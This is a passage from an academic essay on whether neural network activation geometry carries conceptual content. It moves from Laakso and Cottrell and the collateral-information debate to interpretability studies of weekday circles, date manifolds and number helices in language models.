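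For each encoding they trained five networks from different random starting weights. Each network had three hidden units, the units between input and output. In a second experiment they used only the real and sequential encodings and varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. The real encoding included all 61 measurements. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn.

| Hidden layers compared | Correlation of distances |
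|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings with one another | Above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding, second experiment | About 0.3 |

The figure of 0.934 is good evidence that spaces with different numbers of dimensions can be compared. The networks also did more than copy their inputs, since distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances between the inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one.

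The evidence about different "species" is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs already correlated with each other at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding differed much from the others, and the correlation between networks trained on it and networks trained on the real encoding fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right. But if both kinds of network had learned to sort the colours, such a low correlation casts some doubt on whether the method measures shared content.

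The shared labels would also have raised the correlations by themselves. Suppose that two networks pack the five colours into tight clusters of equal size, evenly spaced along a line, but in unrelated orders. About a fifth of all pairs of samples have the same colour, and these pairs are close together in both networks. This produces an average correlation of about 0.44, even though the networks share only the grouping by colour, so zero is the wrong baseline for the reported correlations. Those within an encoding are far above 0.44, so the networks probably did share more than the grouping.

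### Collateral information

Churchland called these results a decisive answer to the challenge, but Fodor and Lepore replied that the results answered a different question. Each dimension of a network's activation space measures how active one unit is, whereas the dimensions in a theory of meaning are properties such as hardness or redness. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how networks with different numbers of units can be in similar states, which Fodor and Lepore compared to explaining how a tube and a transistor can both be amplifiers. The claim that states with similar geometry have similar content still needed an argument.

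They also described a case in which two concepts have matching positions but seem to differ in content. Two people place rocks at the same point on scales from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. One of them also has scales for how animate and how abstract a thing is, and thinks that rocks are livelier than turtles and as abstract as numbers. Their concepts agree on all three shared scales, yet it would be odd to say that they think of rocks in similar ways. In a milder case, someone has heard of Guadalajara and believes that Nebraska is a thousand miles from it. This person's concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that other people lack, and we cannot tell from the geometry whether that matters.

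Philosophers call this the collateral-information problem, because it concerns beliefs about a thing that seem incidental to the concept of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of two people who know such different things about their grandmothers that the measured similarity between their representations would be very low, although both have the concept of a grandmother. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (Calvo Garzón, 2003) argues that Laakso and Cottrell's technique can't solve the problem. Their experiments didn't test whether it can, because all of their networks learned about the same samples with the same five labels and so had very little collateral information to differ over.

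Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, avoids the problem by using distances only to sort activations into clusters, and treating the clusters as the vehicles of content. On this account, a cluster represents a property that its members share and that matters for the network's task. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had clusters for vowels and for consonants. Two networks can have clusters with the same contents in different arrangements, in which case a low correlation wouldn't show a difference in content.

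Shea considers and rejects the idea that the arrangement is a further layer of content, similar to Frege's senses. Someone who thinks that Hesperus appears in the evening has to activate their concepts of both Hesperus and the evening. But activity in one cluster doesn't activate the clusters near it, and the closeness of two clusters doesn't itself represent anything. This seems right for a network that uses a cluster only to produce a label. It's less clear for a language model, where an activation influences many later states and its position near other items might affect which of them come up next. Shea leaves it to further experiments to show whether the arrangement is worth comparing at all.

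Shea also suggests how a theory with both sense and reference could avoid holism. Suppose someone believes that dogs and cats are hairy. We could let the sense of "dog" depend on the referent of "hairy" but not on its sense. Changes in what the person believes about cats would then alter the sense of "hairy" without affecting the sense of "dog". This requires giving up Frege's principle that sense determines reference, because if the referent of "hairy" depended on its sense, the changes would spread through the referent to the sense of "dog".

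For representational geometry, this suggests first identifying what each activation refers to by its causal relations, and then describing how the network presents that referent by the activation's position relative to others. Churchland's 1998 formulation, which Shea quotes, already bases content on both position relative to other contentful points and causal relations to the environment. It is in effect a two-factor theory with distances in place of inferences. In such a theory, position does not fix reference and can be shared only to a degree, so the theory might supply modes of presentation but not Fregean senses. Even that depends on whether distances can stand in for inferences.

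### Can distances stand in for inferences?

The distance between two activations is the same in both directions, so it can't show which way an inference runs. "It's a sparrow" implies "it's a bird", but not the reverse. For example, let the vector for "bird" be (1, 0) and the vector for "sparrow" be (1, 1), where the second coordinate represents whatever is special about sparrows. Suppose a later stage allows an inference from *x* to *y* whenever no coordinate of *y* is larger than the same coordinate of *x*. It will allow the inference from sparrow to bird and block the reverse. A stage with the opposite rule would reverse the inference without changing the vectors or the distance between them.

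One reply is that geometry includes directions as well as distances. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) cites evidence that language models encode abstract relations in the offset between two vectors, which is the result of subtracting one from the other. The offset from France to Paris has a direction, and adding it to the vector for Italy might lead to the vector for Rome. This improves on distance, but an arrangement that contains the offset from France to Paris also contains the reverse offset. If the model infers the capital from the country, this is because some layer adds the country-to-capital offset.

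Nearby points can also have very different consequences. Fodor and Lepore point out that a landscape with a tiger in it is much like the same landscape without one, and that telling such situations apart is a large part of what cognition is for. The same difficulty arises in explaining action, since someone who wants a diamond and believes that a shop has something very similar to diamonds may have no reason to go there.

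It is easy to see how this could happen in a network. Suppose that a read-out multiplies an activation *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. Its results for two activations *x* and *y* then differ by

*W*(*x* − *y*).

If *W* maps some direction to zero, then differences between *x* and *y* in that direction have no effect, however large, while a small difference in another direction may have a large effect. Suppose a read-out depends only on whether the second coordinate is positive. It gives opposite results for (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which are 0.2 apart, and the same result for (10, 0.1) and (−10, 0.1), which are 20 apart. A measure that weights all directions equally, as Laakso and Cottrell's does, would wrongly count the first pair as similar and the second as different.

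Finally, a role includes transitions that the positions of the points don't determine. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for "true" and "false". "And" and "or" give different results only when one input is true and the other is false. Two networks could have the same four vectors for these symbols, with the same distances between them, but the vector that works as "and" in one could work as "or" in the other because the layers that combine the vectors have different weights. Fodor and Lepore make a related point about brains. A pattern of activity in a group of neurons might cause an animal to flee, but if the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might cause something else or nothing.

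A weaker claim survives these objections, namely that geometry expresses conceptual role only where a read-out depends on that geometry. In such cases, what the network does with an activation depends on where it lies relative to other activations, not merely on whether it can be distinguished from them.

A network with a circular code for weekdays could find tomorrow by rotating today's vector or by using a lookup table. With a lookup table, any arrangement that kept the seven vectors apart would work, so the circle wouldn't matter to this inference. Replacing Monday's activation with Thursday's wouldn't show which method the network uses, because both would give "Friday". Moving the activation gradually around the circle would be a better test. With rotation, the result would move around at the same rate, while with a lookup table it would probably stay at one answer and then jump to the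 next. Such interventions suit Block's definition, which counts what a thought would have led to as part of its role.

### Where the debate about language models stands

A similar condition now appears in theories of what it takes for a network to represent something. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that naturalistic theories of content have largely converged on requiring that a state carries information and that later processing uses it. A match between relations among activations and relations among things in the world therefore counts as representation only if the system's success at its task depends on the match, because such matches are trivially easy to find. They consider it controversial whether large language models exploit any real-world structures in this way, though they accept the evidence for the Othello network.

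They also doubt that conceptual-role semantics applies to language models as easily as Piantadosi and Hill suggest, partly because of holism and the difficulty of deriving truth conditions from roles. They think it unclear whether the correlations a model learns by predicting text are inferential roles or only simulate them. Block's roles also include links to the senses and to behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense. This last worry seems less serious for agents that connect a language model to external tools, although the model still deals with the world mostly through text.

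Søgaard is more optimistic and argues that both internal structure and external causes contribute to reference in language models. Some philosophers deny that these models have any semantics, and others, including Piantadosi and Hill, allow them inferential semantics but not reference. Those who allow reference disagree about whether it comes from the structure of a model's vector space, the model's place in a chain of human communication, or only the feedback people give to chatbots. The main evidence for structure is that the vector spaces of different languages are similar enough for researchers to extract a bilingual dictionary by matching their shapes, without knowing any translations in advance.

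That is impressive, but it depends on the shapes being irregular. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle match the days of the week in 14 equally good ways, because one can rotate the week or run it backwards without changing any distance. So the geometry alone could not determine which point is Monday. Some of Søgaard's evidence that models use their geometry is the right kind, because it concerns the use of vector offsets in particular inferences. But Søgaard also cites the finding that models whose geometry better matches other languages or knowledge bases perform better, which might only show that good training improves both.

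Søgaard argues against the view that chatbots are the only language models that can refer. Fine-tuning might leave a model unchanged, in which case only one of two identical models could refer, and Søgaard finds this absurd. A two-factor theorist could accept it, since the models would have the same conceptual roles and differ only in their history. By contrast, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects the suggestion that relations between concepts, such as conceptual roles, could by themselves give a model's words their meanings.

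None of these positions has to treat geometry as a mode of presentation, even where a model uses it. When a network relies on a circular arrangement of weekdays, one could say that it represents an additional fact, that the days come in a repeating order. The network can be right or wrong about that order, so the circle would add coarse-grained content rather than a finer way of thinking about Monday. For Monday's position on the circle to count as a way of thinking about Monday, the network would have to be able to represent Monday without it.

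## The circle of weekdays and months

Some language models use roughly the circular code for weekdays, with Sunday next to Monday. The best-known evidence is in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which found circles for weekdays and months, showed that moving a day to another place on the circle changes a model's answers, and suggested that the circle represents time as continuous. The evidence for the circle has held up well since then, but the suggestion about continuous time has not.

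### When two dimensions make one feature

Engels and colleagues doubted that every concept in a language model has a single direction. A circle takes up two dimensions, but so do any two unrelated concepts together. They therefore needed a definition of a two-dimensional feature that excludes such pairs.

On their definition, a *d*-dimensional feature assigns a point in a *d*-dimensional space to each input it applies to. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the space so that its coordinates split into two groups, *a* and *b*, in either of these ways:

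- *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The points fall into two sets that don't overlap, and one of the sets lies entirely where *b* = 0. Their example is a code that gives each breed of dog its own axis.

A continuous circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to at most two values, however we rotate the circle, and no straight line contains more than two of the circle's points. The orthogonal weekday code is reducible because each day has its own axis.

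Real activations are too noisy to meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The information score is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations, and the band score is the largest share of points that fit in a thin straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high information score and a low band score.

Under the strict definition, weekdays would be a reducible feature if a model represented them as seven perfectly sharp and equally common points, because a line through any two of the points would contain two-sevenths of the distribution. So it matters to the original claim whether the activations form a ring or just seven points. Engels and colleagues note that continuity would improve the band score, although they don't require it.

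They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that has to rebuild each point on a circle from as few dictionary items as possible tends to learn many items that point in slightly different directions around the circle. So they grouped items with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

For GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, they sorted about 25,000 items into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half. The most striking groups were circles for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. In the larger Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 groups and again found circles for weekdays and months, but no other clear case. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses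 most of them.

The Mistral circles also contained some words that name neither a day nor a month. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. So a word can fit naturally between two days on the circle, though "weekend" means both days together rather than a time between them.

### Moving a day around the circle

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered all 49 combinations of a weekday and a number from one to seven, and all 144 of a month and a number from one to twelve.

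| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well on the task as random guessing, which would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right. So a circle need not support calendar reasoning.

A circular code should also make neighbouring days easier to confuse. Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were one day too early and none was one day too late. Random disturbances on a circle would cause errors in both directions, so Mistral may have been miscounting instead. Llama's mistakes look nothing like confusion between neighbours, since 18 of its 20 wrong answers were "Tuesday" or "Thursday", whatever the right answer was.

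The interventions give stronger evidence. Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activation at the weekday in the prompt to a point on a circle. If *α* is the number of the day, counting from zero, its point is

(cos(2π*α*/7), sin(2π*α*/7)).

They then replaced the day's point with that of another day, set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, and measured the change in the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, replacing these two coordinates had almost as much effect on the answer as replacing the entire activation. The effect faded in later layers, and separate tests on Mistral showed that the information about the day moves to the end of the prompt between layers 15 and 17.

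This is good evidence that the circle carries the information about which day the question mentions. It doesn't show that the model depends on the order of the days, since a lookup table could also take the two coordinates and return an answer. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation gradually, through 100 angles and a range of distances from the centre, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day, which has to jump from one of the seven days to another whether the model rotates the activation or looks up the answer.

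The evidence for continuous time came from a much simpler test. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane where the weekdays varied most. The early versions lay slightly towards the previous day and the late versions slightly towards the next, as one would expect if the circle represented continuous time through the week. They didn't test whether these small shifts affected the model's behavior.

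### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked at the whole distribution of answers instead of only the top one. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer. They averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points, one for each day of the week, and fitted a smooth closed curve through these points.

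They did the same for the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. To compare two outputs *p* and *q*, they used the Hellinger distance,

*d*(*p*, *q*) = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2,

which is the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities, up to a constant. The outputs also formed a loop, because the model gave most of the probability to one day and most of the remainder to its neighbours.

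Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly, at 0.89 and 0.53. These correlations are less informative about continuity than they look, because distances between days along any two loops that pass through seven evenly spaced days in the same order would correlate perfectly, whatever happened between the days.

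Wurgaft and colleagues used steering to test the points between days. They replaced the activation with each of 50 points on a path from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes went to words that aren't days. This makes geometric sense, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday on an even circle is less than a quarter of the radius from the centre, far from where any day normally lies.

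They also added up how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when steering along the activation curve and 0.93 when steering in a straight line. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. They then worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve, and the path they found was much more like the activation curve than a straight line was.

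The results show that steering along a curve works better than steering along a straight line for changing the model's answer gradually. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the same work, describes the activations as seven clusters in a circle. That arrangement is enough to explain the steering results, because a path around the circle from Monday to Thursday passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, the model divides its probability between the two days. This could reflect uncertainty about which day to name, or only that steering has set the activation to a mixture of two answers.

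Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs in these tasks are the concepts themselves, so the structure of the concept shows directly in the answers. They also steered at layer 28, where the model is about to produce its answer, so the curve may reflect the model's preparation to output the word "Tuesday" more than its representation of the day.

### Seven points or a ring

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the continuous reading directly. They fitted the same kind of curve but steered at the weekday token in layer 2, so that most of the network still processed the change. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which don't require the model to name a day next. Together, the seven weekdays had 2% of the next-token probability at the end of these sentences, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions.

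Equal steps around the curve had very unequal effects. The output and the late activations hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast with the arithmetic questions, so the new sentences weren't the cause. Their explanation is that activations near the output translate fairly directly into logits, while the layers after an early change can exaggerate some differences and suppress others.

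They then measured sensitivity more directly using the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the layer-28 activation responds to a tiny change in each coordinate at layer 2. The overall size of its entries had seven minima, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity extended inward and outward from the days like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that the activations a model produces naturally often lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. The minima therefore suggest that only the seven days are normal states for the model.

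The strength of this evidence depends on the direction of the change. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The effect along the ring is large in the two newer models, but the overall effect is only 12% in Llama and practically absent in GPT-2 XL. Part of the effect comes from the logits for the day names. When Gupta and colleagues excluded those names from the output, the effect shrank, but the seven peaks remained.

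Layer 2's early position may also matter. The activation at "Tuesday" has undergone little processing by then and is probably still close to the vector for the word. Since there are seven such words, seven separate states at this layer would be unsurprising, even if the model later builds something continuous. The tests of what lies between the days are more informative because they also examine later layers.

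For time of day, they used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. The hour varied almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle, and the main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to that plane. They reproduced the small shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen, of early times towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the circle were a seven-day clock with noon at each day's point, times close to midnight would be about 26 degrees from that point. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts similar in size to those for clock times.

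They also checked whether the model used these shifts. They gave Llama prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour it predicted. On the continuous reading, steering halfway to the next or previous day should change the predicted time by about twelve hours, but it changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of equal size off the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model has a representation of clock time that affects its predictions, but that representation isn't the position on the ring.

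Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. This would fit the smooth shifts in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly each favoured one day. As the sentences became more balanced, the activations moved inward along the spoke of one day or the other, not around the ring. When the two days were evenly balanced, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than for sentences that specified one day, and the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed.

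For days two or three apart, the activations formed two separate clusters instead of lying at an angle halfway between the days. This counts against the model simply averaging the two days, which would also move the activations inward, since the midpoint of a straight line between the days is inside the circle. For neighbouring days the spokes were too close together to tell. This test is weaker than the one for clock time, partly because it used activations from the full stop and involved no intervention. The same researchers found that in ordinary text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size after the weekday token.

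Finally, they looked for anything else that might fill the gaps. They plotted the activations at the final token of 32,799 passages of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. The gaps looked well filled, because the typical scatter around a day's average was 0.65 times the radius of the ring, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. But most of that scatter came from context that moved all seven days together, without turning the ring. When they replaced the last word of each passage with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven distinct clusters appeared.

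Gupta and colleagues claim only that the arcs between the days don't represent anything intermediate, not that the circular arrangement is meaningless. They say that it isn't yet clear why plateaus form or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural states, and that the high sensitivity between days might be specific to the way they fitted the curve. They also studied only the weekday circle, where discrete states are perhaps unusually likely because there are only seven days. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

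The year might be a better place to look for a continuous circle, because it has 365 dates. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, tested several shapes for dates such as "the 16th of January". For each shape, they looked for a linear projection of the activations that made the distances between dates as close as possible to those on the shape. On a unit circle, two dates separated by a fraction *δ* of a year are 2 sin(π*δ*) apart, which puts 31 December next to 1 January. They then checked the fit on held-out dates.

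Dates fitted a circle well. Adding noise to the directions that carried such shapes consistently harmed the models' reasoning about time, while equal noise in random directions had little effect. So the year is a more promising candidate than the week for a circle with something between its points. But this result shows only that the models need the information in those directions. The same noise would also harm a model that used the dates but not their circular order. Nobody has yet run tests like those of Gupta and colleagues on the circle of dates.

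### What the weekday circle represents

We might attribute at least three contents to the activation for Tuesday. It might represent Tuesday, or Tuesday as the day between Monday and Wednesday, or Tuesday as a stretch of continuous time.

The evidence clearly supports the claim that the circle coordinates represent plain content such as "Tuesday". When Engels and colleagues replaced one day's two coordinates with another's, the models answered largely as if the question had mentioned the other day. This content is coarse-grained, and a network that gave each day its own orthogonal direction could have it too.

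The evidence is against "Tuesday as a stretch of continuous time", at least for the models and positions tested. The activations don't spread out along the ring as the hour changes, and moving them along the ring doesn't change the hour. The models seem to represent day and hour more like the columns and rows of a weekly planner, where 11 pm on Monday is at the bottom of one column and 1 am on Tuesday is at the top of the next, far apart although only two hours separate them. A model could still compute that the times are close, but it would need a further step to do so.

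"Tuesday as the day between Monday and Wednesday" is the hardest to judge. The order of the days is certainly in the activations, and it survives changes of context. It also affects the model's behaviour somewhat, because shifting the activation modestly along the ring changes Tuesday to Monday or Wednesday, not Friday. In an orthogonal code, all the other days would be equally close substitutes for Tuesday. When a model is about to answer a weekday question, the neighbours of its chosen day get most of the remaining probability.

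But none of this shows that a model relies on the order when it reasons. A lookup table would produce the step-like response to early steering, but so could a model that first settles on the nearest day and then rotates, so the steps don't rule out rotation. The evidence against rotation is more direct for months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers and not by moving around the circle. The arrangement could also be a by-product of the training text, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*.

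The evidence therefore supports only a weak version of this attribution. Tuesday's position between Monday and Wednesday affects which days the model would confuse it with, but nobody has shown that any inference about weekdays depends on this position.

A Frege case would also need two encodings of one day. The arithmetic questions supply these, one at the weekday in the question and the other at the position where the model gives its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues could change the answer by steering at the weekday token up to about layer 14, but at the answer position only after layer 18. However, the two vectors have different roles in the task, much as hearing "Tuesday" differs from saying it, and this is enough to explain their different effects. The closest thing to a failure to connect them is Mistral's wrong answers to all seven questions of the form "Seven days from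 Tuesday is", where the answer is the day in the question. These errors are probably just poor arithmetic, since Mistral's wrong answers for five and six days were also too early.

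## Numbers on a helix

Addition is a better place than calendar arithmetic to look for an inference that depends on how activations are arranged. A network could memorise the 49 combinations of a weekday and a number up to seven, but there are 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so a method that uses relations among numbers would save a lot of memory. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that language models have such a method, in which the activation for each number marks a point on a kind of helix and the model adds two numbers by adding angles.

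### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave all 10,000 problems to three open models with six to eight billion parameters. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three have a single token for each number involved.

They first examined GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 after the model's first layer and found two patterns. Along the direction in which the activations varied most, their position increased roughly linearly with the number. The activations also had repeating patterns, which appeared as peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in a Fourier transform, a method that breaks a sequence into waves of different periods. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each step is directly above the one ten steps earlier.

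Their formula for the activation of a number *a* is

*h*(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*),

where *B*(*a*) is a list of nine values:

*B*(*a*) = (*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)).

The first value grows with the number. Each pair of a cosine and a sine, called a Fourier feature, gives a point that goes round a circle once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. The matrix *C* sets each value's direction in activation space. The first value and a single pair would trace an ordinary helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape traced by the first value and all four pairs a generalized helix.

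Choosing the periods took some judgement. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, and they included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The formula covers only numbers below 100, because GPT-J's activations jump to a different region at 100.

To fit *C*, they reduced the activations at a layer to their first 100 principal components, predicted these from *B*(*a*) by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full width of the model. To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran the model on a problem such as *a*′ + *b*, replaced the activation at *a*′ with the one for *a*, and measured how much the logit for the answer to *a* + *b* rose, averaged over 100 pairs of problems. They then repeated the test using only the helix's approximation of the activation for *a* and, for comparison, approximations from the first nine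 principal components and from a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest effect of each replacement at any layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
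| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole activation. It had a larger effect than the top nine principal components, which capture as much of the variation as any nine directions can, so the helix seems to pick out the variation that matters for adding. Removing the helix from the activation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. The circles without the line scored 6.83, so they account for most of the helix's effect.

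The helix was less successful on other tasks. Solving *x* − *a* = 0 only requires repeating *a*, yet the helix had about two-thirds of the full effect. The activation for a number must therefore contain useful information that the formula leaves out.

### The Clock algorithm

Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, and we can work this out by adding the angle the hour hand turns in four hours to its angle at ten o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained on this sort of arithmetic add angles in a similar way, using what is now called the Clock algorithm, although some use a different algorithm called Pizza. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models use the Clock algorithm for ordinary addition.

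For example, 27 and 15 can be added on the circle of period 10 by adding their angles. Each step is 36 degrees, so 27 is at 972 degrees, or 252 after two full turns, and 15 is at 540 degrees, or 180 after one. These angles add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after another full turn. That is two steps, so the last digit of the sum is 2. The other circles work the same way.

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 15 | Sum | Result |
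|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Last digit 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | 42 |

The period-100 circle in the bottom row would be enough if activations were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small disturbance could turn 42 into 41 or 43. The period-10 circle gives the last digit with ten times the spacing, so the period-100 circle only has to distinguish 42 from 32 and 52. For answers of 100 or more, the network also needs the line, because a sum such as 67 + 58 lands at 90 degrees on the period-100 circle, which could mean 25 or 125.

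Kantamneni and Tegmark think models use circles because of this tolerance of noise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers by adding their positions on the line, they got the right result less than 20% of the time for answers up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

In GPT-J, they divide the algorithm into four steps:

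1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between token positions, bring both helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14.
3. In layers 14 to 18, mainly the MLPs, which process each position separately, produce a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. In layers 19 to 27, the MLPs and a few attention heads convert this helix into logits for the answer.

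There is good evidence that the helix for *a* + *b* exists and matters. At some layers, inserting a nine-term approximation of the helix at the last token worked better than inserting 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs to the 4,587 most influential neurons, about 1% of the total, as waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* with the same four periods. Using these modelled inputs in place of the real ones preserved roughly 75% of performance.

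The weak point is step 3. To add angles, a network has to multiply, because

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs compute something like this, but they couldn't isolate the computation. The helix for *a* + *b* had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which probably uses other methods as well.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the account well. When it gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. A shift of ten leaves the position on three of the four circles unchanged. Answers that were ten too low weren't significantly more common when the last digits of *a* and *b* required a carry, which is evidence against the more familiar explanation, a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final conversion into logits, which promotes answers at intervals of ten. Knowing only that the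 answer was 42 gives no reason to expect 32 more often than 41, so the form of the encoding explains a pattern of errors that the referent doesn't.

### Digit by digit

Errors of ten would also occur if models represented each digit separately. Levy and Geva (2024) defend this view in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. They also asked it for the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model that compared positions on a line should have been much more accurate on 121 and 221 than on 121 and 122.

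Levy and Geva then trained a circular probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000, in several bases. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral 7B. Accuracy in other bases was typically no more than 20%, though it was somewhat higher in base 5. A single circular probe for the entire number succeeded less than 1% of the time. Mistral tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, but Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, so separate digit tokens can't fully explain these results.

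They also intervened on Llama with prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Reversing both coordinates on the circle for the tens digit moves that digit halfway round, from 7 to 2, so the answer should become 325. The model gave exactly the predicted answer in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the units and hundreds, and came close in about half of cases. A comparable change to a linear code produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time. So the digit circles have some causal role, but the model evidently has other information about the number too.

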